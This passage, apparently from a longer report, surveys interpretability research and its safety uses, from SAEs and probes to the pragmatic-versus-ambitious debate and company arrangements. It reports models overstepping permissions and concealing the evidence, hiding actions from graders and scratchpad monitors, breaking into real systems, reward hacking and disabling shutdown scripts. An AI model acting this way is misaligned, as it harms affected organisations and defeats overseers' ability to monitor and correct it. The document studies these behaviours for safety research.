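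Because of the harmless habit, the researchers knew the right answer, which Anthropic did not for Sonnet 4.5. They took the direction from the model before the extra training, so that it couldn't simply encode what they had taught. The steering did not require an SAE. The work came out of Nanda's stream at MATS and is one of the clearest examples of newcomers producing something that a safety team can use.

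### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos

Anthropic used the model's internals more heavily when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an episode in which the model needed to edit something it had no access to. It inserted code into a file to give itself permission, then removed the evidence and described the removal as innocent tidying. Latents for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. An activation verbaliser, which translates activations into sentences, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for the step.

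The SAE came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods. Anthropic's researchers used gradients, which are also used in training, to estimate which latents had influenced the behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a list of the latents that were active. Other latents in the assessment had labels such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

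These labels don't prove that the model was lying, because a latent for lying can be active when a model isn't lying, and automatic descriptions of latents are often unreliable. Agreement between two different tools strengthens the evidence, but its strength also depends on how often the same latents are active when a model tidies up for honest reasons.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, treated the readings as one of several warning signs. It describes a training episode in which the model worked out how to hide its actions from the grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, where it normally reasons in words. A monitor that reads only the scratchpad would have missed it. The institute also repeats Anthropic's statement that nearly all of the severe incidents involved earlier internal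 versions of the model.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, similarly reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive.

### The 2026 incident investigations

Later in 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covered four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

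Anthropic found these cases by searching text. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was found in a batch the search had missed. Anthropic then ran an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

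The investigators examined the models' internals afterwards to find out why the models had acted as they did. According to *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, they analysed activations and resampled the transcripts, rerunning them from a chosen point to see what else the model might have done. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

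Recklessness and concealment need different remedies, but the same transcript can sometimes fit either explanation. Activations are therefore worth reading even when every action is recorded. However, the investigators combined several methods, so it is hard to say whether they would have reached a different conclusion without the activations.

The UK AI Security Institute discovered another case when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute first noticed the problem in the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report from the institute.

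In all five cases, people learned of the danger from what a model had done. No public account describes a company discovering a serious incident because a latent or probe triggered an alarm. Companies may have such alarms internally, and one that stopped a model in time might never be reported publicly.

### Weight in Anthropic's risk report

Companies now also write formal arguments about whether their models are safe enough to use, and these give a rough measure of how much interpretability counts in that judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, none of which mentions interpretability.

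Evidence from a model's internals is most relevant to the third claim, that severe misalignment affecting the model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training it actually used, and an alignment assessment of the resulting models. Readings of activations can contribute to that assessment, alongside much ordinary testing. Much of the rest of the argument concerns how well models could act in secret and whether monitoring, restricted computing environments and human review would limit the harm.

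One limitation stated in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Interpretability could matter a great deal here. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment shows one way to investigate, but it doesn't reliably measure how many tests a model has recognised.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

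The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing. If they are right about the main reason for the report's conclusion, deleting every interpretability result would hardly change that conclusion. That will change as models become more capable, because a company will then have to show what its models are trying to do. METR was not confident that Anthropic's current methods would detect a higher risk.

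### Proteins, DNA and headlines

SAEs work on any network that has activations, and biologists took them up quickly. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind. They compared the latents with databases of known features of each part of a protein, such as the places where other molecules attach. In the best layer, 2,548 latents were interpretable, and they matched as many as 143 known biological concepts, compared with 15 for individual neurons.

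The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because an SAE has many more latents than the layer has neurons and so has more chances to match something. But researchers in biology have a check that they lack with language models. If a latent seems to mark a binding site, they can look the site up or test it in a laboratory. Some latents also led Simon and Zou to proteins that seemed to have features missing from the databases.

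Social scientists have used SAEs to study text itself. Rajiv Movva, Kenny Peng and colleagues described a method for this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025). For example, a researcher might have thousands of headlines and know how often people clicked on each. The method uses a standard language tool to convert each headline into a list of numbers, trains an SAE on the lists, and picks the latents that best predict clicks. A language model reads headlines that activate each chosen latent and proposes a description, such as "mentions a surprising personal story". The description becomes a hypothesis that the researcher can test on other headlines.

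On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as earlier methods that relied on language models, with far less computation. Peng is also first author of the 2025 paper arguing that SAEs are best for discovering unknown concepts, and the headline study supports that argument. The user doesn't need latents that match the network's own units, because they can discard any hypothesis that fails on new headlines.

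Work like this helps safety when it improves a tool that researchers then use on language models. Biology can be used to test whether a new kind of SAE finds real structure, since many of the answers are already known. Researchers could also apply the headline method to answers from two versions of a model, to suggest what had changed between them. A study that only runs a standard SAE on a protein model may be good biology, but it doesn't help a safety team work out whether a chatbot is deceiving its users. A hypothesis about headlines also reveals nothing about the language tool that supplied the numbers.

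### Goodfire

Business interest in the field centres on the interpretability company Goodfire. One of its first partners was the Arc Institute, a biology research centre that built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. When Goodfire announced its first large funding round, of $50 million, it quoted the institute's co-founder Patrick Hsu, who said that Goodfire's tools had extracted new biological concepts from Evo 2. A customer's praise in a funding announcement is weak evidence that the tools had done this, but it shows that the customer was interested in finding such concepts.

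SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported a second funding round in February that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. By then the company listed the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft among its partners and described its purpose as understanding and editing models that would otherwise be black boxes. It now offers versions of its platform for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision.

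Some of Goodfire's research is directly about safety. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examines models that get a good score by cheating, for example by copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. The study tested three strong open models on three benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers defined reward hacking broadly, and the signs they looked for included recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Many of these cases are much milder than breaking into a computer system to steal the answers.

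The team wrote simple artificial code examples and used a difference in means to find a direction for cheating inside the models. It then checked which ordinary internet texts activated this direction most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information it would need later. Neither text resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent cheating in a fairly general sense.

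Probes for this signal caught cases that a second language model missed when reading the first model's written reasoning, and worked on kinds of data they weren't trained on. They also take much less compute to run than a second model. Goodfire proposes using them to stop a training run while the model is cheating, or to find broken tasks that reward cheating. A company could also penalise the model whenever the probe activates, but that might teach the model to cheat in ways the probe doesn't detect.

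The method does not need an SAE, although some of the study's 18 authors, including Atticus Geiger, know SAEs well. A company that sells interpretability therefore made the same practical choice as Google DeepMind.

Goodfire also traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual examples from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It then tested targeted fixes that kept the model's other improvements. Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models along with their data and code, described the project in September 2026. Outsiders can trace behaviour this way only when a developer releases the training data, which the largest companies don't.

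### Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire after its own AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's staff were struggling in summer 2026 to understand how the breaches had happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, also in The Information, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work on readable neurons.

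Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from within. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment.

The four organisations have different jobs. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR sets its own priorities within an agreed training run, and Apollo will publish two reports on whether models could work against their developers. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work but welcomes it because it gives OpenAI more help with interpretability.

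Contract work can improve safety directly, since the people who read the findings can change the training run, which an outside critic can't do. It is less useful as a check on OpenAI, because OpenAI is both the client and the company under examination. Debugging a training run can also make the model more capable, and the same finding may improve both safety and capability. Goodfire has agreed to publish some of what it learns as the work goes on, so outsiders may eventually be able to judge whether reading a frontier model's internals caught problems that OpenAI's other tests missed.

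## Statements by researchers: where the effort should go

Researchers were already arguing about the field's direction in 2023, before most newcomers had published anything. Some of the sharpest critics worked on AI safety. They agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous but doubted that studying neurons and circuits was a good way to make it safer.

### Warnings from 2023

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of twelve blog posts, that researchers should treat interpretability as engineering, which means giving a tool a task and checking whether it can do it. He asked why interpretability had produced so few tools that helped with real problems if its point was to help people align very capable systems. He thought that most of the research wasn't very productive and that engineers working on alignment hardly used it.

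Casper had helped build one such test, which he discussed in a May 2023 interview with Filan. It checks whether interpretability tools can find a "Trojan horse" that someone has hidden in a network. Whoever plants the Trojan knows the right answer, so it is clear when a tool fails. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used the same idea. Broad comparisons of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods didn't appear until early 2025, so researchers had this advice for well over a year before acting on it.

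One defence of the field is that young fields are often useless at first. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, even the sceptic who spoke first accepted this and counted the early SAE results in the field's favour. But the sceptic objected that existing explanations accounted for too little of models' performance. On that view, the field was still far from its ambitious goal and probably from being useful.

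In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie challenged the reasons people gave for doing interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He went through nearly all of the "theories of impact" that Neel Nanda had listed, which were accounts of how interpretability might reduce the risk from AI. Segerie rejected the idea that interpretability would help people predict future systems, because researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour they had already seen. He also rejected auditing models for deception, one of the founders' main hopes. In general, he thought it better to pursue each goal directly than to hope that one line of research would achieve them all, and he warned that successful interpretability could make models more capable.

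Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, since it is very hard to foresee what a breakthrough will make possible. The next month, Segerie debated Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. Segerie opened by claiming that auditing for deception was out of reach. Another reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, began by arguing that a blanket critic must show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, and that showing most current papers are useless is not nearly enough.

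### Whether interpretability took people from other safety work

Segerie also thought that safety researchers were neglecting better projects, such as finding ways to prevent deception rather than detect it. If he was right, junior researchers who chose interpretability could have done more useful work elsewhere. One reader commented on the post that Segerie had listed the alternatives without arguing that they were valuable. For example, Segerie had asserted that Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had more impact than most interpretability researchers.

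Whether interpretability drew people away from other safety work depends on what they would have done otherwise. MATS's survey of its winter 2023–24 fellows gives only a rough idea, because it included fellows in all research areas and asked what they would have done without MATS, not without interpretability. Over a third expected that they would have done alignment research anyway, so interpretability could have taken some of them from other safety problems. About a fifth expected that they would have had an unrelated job at a technology company, in which case it could not have.

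The argument is strongest where places are limited. A fellowship with 60 places that gives 30 to interpretability has 30 left for everything else, however many people apply. The argument is much weaker for physicists such as Max Tegmark, who might otherwise have stayed in physics, and for language researchers who had studied the insides of models for years.

According to Stephen McAleese's estimates, paid safety work outside interpretability also grew after 2022. Interpretability therefore doesn't seem to have shrunk the rest of the field, although other subjects might have grown faster without it.

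### Urgency and doubt in 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in April 2025 calling for much more interpretability research. He pointed out that companies can discover a jailbreak only by running into it, and that a huge number are possible. Looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also argued that businesses avoid using AI in high-stakes finance and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on what it does. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years.

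His examples describe what interpretability could do if it worked. They are a good reason to fund it, but they don't show that it will work. The month before, Google DeepMind had described a simple probe for harmful requests, which showed that a company could get some of the benefit without understanding much about the model.

In May, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued against Amodei's position. Dan Hendrycks had been sceptical for years. A comment posted later that year, evidently by him, gives this as the reason he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research topics. The comment also blames the approach's long dominance on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah and calls the eventual disappointment entirely foreseeable.

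Hendrycks and Hiscott made the field's record look somewhat worse than it was. They wrote that Google DeepMind had announced it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, but the team had said this about basic research on SAEs. They also said the field was more than a decade old, which must include work on image networks done before Olah coined the term in 2020. Most newcomers joined the work on language models, which was about four years old.

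Christopher Potts of Stanford defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a discussion paper for an August meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He answered six objections he often heard. One is that as models become more complex, accurate explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless. He replied that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. This is encouraging but doesn't fully answer the objection. People can record every number in a network, which biologists can't do with a cell, but the record can still be too long to understand.

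He had a stronger answer to the criticism that interpretability never improves models, because he could give examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of tracing an image network's decisions to design a classifier that beat the existing ones. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers.

Potts found safety the hardest objection to answer and largely conceded it. He used the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, not from its circuits or activations. They worked out the causes informally and fixed it by changing the model's training and the instructions OpenAI gave it. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying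 to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

About two months after Potts said he lacked a success story, Anthropic produced something close to one. It used interpretability to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was behaving well in some tests partly because it recognised that they were tests. Potts had advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", do deeper theory and study things people care about. Nanda's team soon drew the opposite lesson from much the same record.

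### The pragmatic turn

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the thinking people do, turn out well. They hoped other researchers with that goal would do the same.

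The team had several reasons. Models had begun to do things that safety researchers had previously only theorised about, such as recognising when they were being tested, so there was more to study. Progress towards full understanding had disappointed the team, in its own work and in other people's. Larger SAEs kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had missed, and always left a sizeable error. When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Finally, most existing methods worked poorly on the models that mattered most, those that reason at length or act as agents.

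The team's remedy is the proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. The team's example is test awareness. The eventual aim is to find out whether future models are safe. A more manageable goal, which the team calls a North Star, is to stop models behaving differently when they are being tested. The proxy task is to take a current model that does this and see whether a method can stop it. Researchers must also check that the method removes the awareness and doesn't change the behaviour in some other way.

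A proxy task is good only if success at it would convince a researcher that the goal was closer. The team gave the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss a model that deceives people strategically. Researchers could then raise the detector's score without getting better at detecting strategic deception.

The team's main cautionary example was its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations with a given number of latents. The team said it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. Lower reconstruction error was clearly better, but nobody knew how low it had to be. The team learned far more when it applied SAEs to a task, such as detecting harmful requests.

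The other main recommendation was to try simple methods first, which the team called method minimalism. The team advised researchers to begin with prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, probes and steering, and to develop something complicated only when these fail. Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet 4.5 tests as his example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change. Sonnet's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. Steering it away from recognising tests brought the rate back to about 8%, and the steering direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite the effort the field had put into them.

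In another case, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being told that it would be shut down before it could finish solving mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with a clear instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

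The team still thought researchers could follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but should then look for a task on which their findings made a difference. If they found none, they should normally move on. The task could be as simple as testing a prediction. For example, researchers who believe that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests can remove that direction and see whether the model stops refusing.

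Under these rules, a project doesn't have to resemble interpretability as people knew it in 2022. The team asked itself whether this was really mechanistic interpretability and answered no. It now wanted to include any work that either used a model's internals or tried to understand the model. That covers the Sonnet steering, which used internals but explained little, and the Gemini investigation, which explained a behaviour without examining any activations.

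### Objections to the pragmatic turn

In the comments on the post, Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. He had made the same argument in 2023 to defend interpretability researchers against Segerie's criticism, but this time he used it against interpretability researchers.

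Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. Ngo clarified that he didn't believe everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He feared that work without any principled understanding might easily do harm, and he regarded mechanistic interpretability as one of only about two areas of AI safety that seemed reliably good. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

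A weakness of Ngo's argument is that it supports every line of research equally. Someone with ten fellowship places and a hundred proposals can't fund them all just because breakthroughs are unpredictable. But the argument does count against a strict two-week limit, since some good ideas take longer to show results.

In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team said this objection might well be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its own members disagreed about how many. It still wanted a marginal shift away from basic science, which it thought was already over-represented because it is what most researchers enjoy. The mix of posters at the New England workshop of August 2025 is consistent with this view. The team found it hard to tell whether too many researchers were working on complete reverse-engineering, because people often discussed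 it but what they did in practice was less clear.

David Bau answered the pragmatists at the field's NeurIPS workshop that December. In the essay *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compared them to Venetian glassmakers, whose spectacles had changed many people's lives. He contrasted them with Galileo, who turned his telescope to the sky with no practical purpose and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle a long-running scientific dispute, and Bau agreed and edited the text. The corrected story is closer to the pragmatists' position, because Galileo had a question that his observations could help to answer.

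Bau described three motives for his laboratory's research. One is to detect when a model's answers differ from what it represents internally, which is the usual safety motive. Another is to find out what thinking is. The third, which he considers the most important, is to help people keep learning about the world as AI becomes more capable, for instance by teaching them things that only AI systems have discovered.

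Some readers who liked the pragmatic approach disagreed about which tasks to choose. One suggested that current models might be misleading because future ones will be more aware of their situation. Researchers can now extract secrets by starting a model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and letting it continue, but a cleverer model might recognise the trick. This reader preferred to test methods on models built to have the expected awareness. Nanda's team generally prefers real models, because artificial ones may behave in odd ways that no future system will share. Both worries are reasonable, and there is not yet much reason to trust a method that works in only one of the two settings.

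*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raises a practical problem with measuring everything by tasks. Methods that use a model's internals take more effort than prompting but have to beat it on the same score. Researchers will keep whatever scores best, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Task performance and understanding were supposed to improve together, but in practice researchers prioritize the score. This is plausible, although SAE researchers had the reverse problem in 2024, when they pursued an elegant measure without checking whether it helped anyone.

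### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's 2024 work on large SAEs, replied to the pragmatists within days, speaking only for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he compared understanding a model to using a debugger, which lets programmers watch each step of a program. Without one, they make the code print messages and guess what is wrong from the output, which takes many attempts and often misleads them. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will still work on a very different system. He wrote that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail one day, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough.

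Nanda's team had complained that ambitious work lacked good feedback. Gao disagreed and gave two tests that could provide it. In the first, a researcher writes down when a feature is active, predicts its values from that description alone, and puts the predictions into the running model. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before. In the second, the researcher disrupts everything outside a proposed circuit. The model should still show the behaviour if the circuit is complete.

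Every existing method scored zero on the strictest versions of such tests. Gao saw this as a sign that there was plenty of progress left to measure. But researchers who need publications may work harder to meet a stricter test and get a result that looks no better than last year's. Gao wanted the field to reward rigour more, which would be especially hard on newcomers in three-month fellowships, who need a paper quickly.

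His best evidence was a comparison with a well-known 2022 study of how a language model identifies which person a sentence refers to. That study's circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total, and the study did not try to explain the model's other main components. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and a person could often understand the whole circuit in a day.

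However, the team had trained new, more interpretable models instead of explaining existing ones. Even in those models, a randomly picked neuron was much harder to understand than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao thought that the method could be extended to existing models, and hoped to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could then use what they learned to try to interpret GPT-2, which is still far less capable than the models companies sell now.

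A critic in the comments questioned whether the goal made sense, since no one can hold every detail of a large model in their head. The critic argued that even answering one question at a time would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could make the answer wrong. The critic also asked how settling for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods would differ from pragmatic interpretability. The question matters for funding because a project that aims at partial answers can be judged by them much sooner.

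Another commenter gave a better reason to continue some ambitious work. Pragmatic methods usually find a warning signal in a model's activations, and a company that trains or selects models against that signal may produce models that hide it. Someone who understands the cause of a problem can correct the cause instead. The commenter also expected AI to do much of the labour eventually, which would make slow research agendas more realistic. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable further encouraged supporters of ambitious work.

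### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had been the main centre of the ambitious programme, so its change of direction was especially significant. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, Lindsey wrote, the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

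Monitoring models by reading what they write may be becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, people will have to monitor those directly.

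Another reason is the growing number of incidents to explain, including models that broke into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was representing when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, and it still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

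Nanda's team had stressed its disappointment with reverse-engineering, whereas Lindsey stressed how much safety teams now needed the work. The two accounts are compatible, since a team close to full understanding would have had less reason to change its approach. Lindsey had also favoured a looser style of research than Nanda. A year earlier, Nanda's team had described Lindsey's group of five as exploring a strange behaviour freely and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. Anthropic's new priorities therefore don't commit its researchers to choosing a proxy task first.

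### Whether newcomers followed fashion

Many newcomers took up SAEs before there was much evidence that the method was useful. Potts tweeted in August 2024 that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because they had no record of empirical successes that justified neglecting other options. He later recalled meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable way to do interpretability. In his experience, most negative results changed few minds until influential people who had worked on SAEs began to criticise the method.

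But safety-motivated laboratories had started this trend. Olah wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023) that Anthropic's team was focusing on superposition to lay the foundations for everything else it hoped to do. Google DeepMind's team later made SAEs one of its main goals. A student who trained an SAE in 2024 was using the same methods and measures as two of the most prominent safety teams, on the problem those teams considered most important.

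The laboratories continued to shape the agenda as it broadened. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has 29 authors, at least 14 of whom gave an affiliation with a safety organisation, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another author was Casper, one of the field's earliest critics.

Founders and newcomers both mistakenly used reconstruction error as a proxy for usefulness, so it would be unfair to blame only the newcomers for drifting away from the safety agenda. Some newcomers also helped to correct the mistake. Subhash Kantamneni's comparison of SAEs with ordinary probes appeared before Google DeepMind announced its change of priorities, although he did the work in Nanda's stream and so wasn't independent of that team. One commenter on the pragmatic post had announced a similar change of direction almost a year earlier.

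The charge of drift makes even less sense for people who never had a safety agenda. Many language researchers were already studying how models handle grammar or meaning, and they kept doing so after they began calling their work mechanistic interpretability. Their arrival lowers the share of papers about safety without changing what anyone else works on.

### What the speakers had at stake

Nearly everyone in this dispute had something to gain from being right. Amodei's company sells AI models, and the cautious industries he described are potential customers. Gao was defending a method his own team had just published. Potts works with the Stanford researchers whose methods compete with SAEs. Hendrycks had doubted the field's prospects years earlier, so its failure would vindicate him.

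In the appendix to its post, Nanda's team denied that it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. This denial is weak evidence by itself, but the team also pointed out that people outside AGI companies, including Casper, had argued for much the same approach. Casper did so in 2023, when he had no product to support and the team was about to spend a year on SAEs.

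Admissions that hurt the speaker are more convincing. Nanda's team had little to gain by saying it had made serious tactical errors in 2024, and Potts weakened his own defence by saying he had no safety success story. These statements are good evidence of what the researchers believed at the time, but they can't show whether full understanding is possible, because a team can abandon a sound idea too early or defend a hopeless one for years.

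Some of the statements can be checked later. Amodei's five to ten years will end between 2030 and 2035. Gao's statement can be checked by whether any team produces an interpretable GPT-1. Lindsey's deadline is the closest, since work that should help within 6 to 18 months ought to show results by mid-2028.
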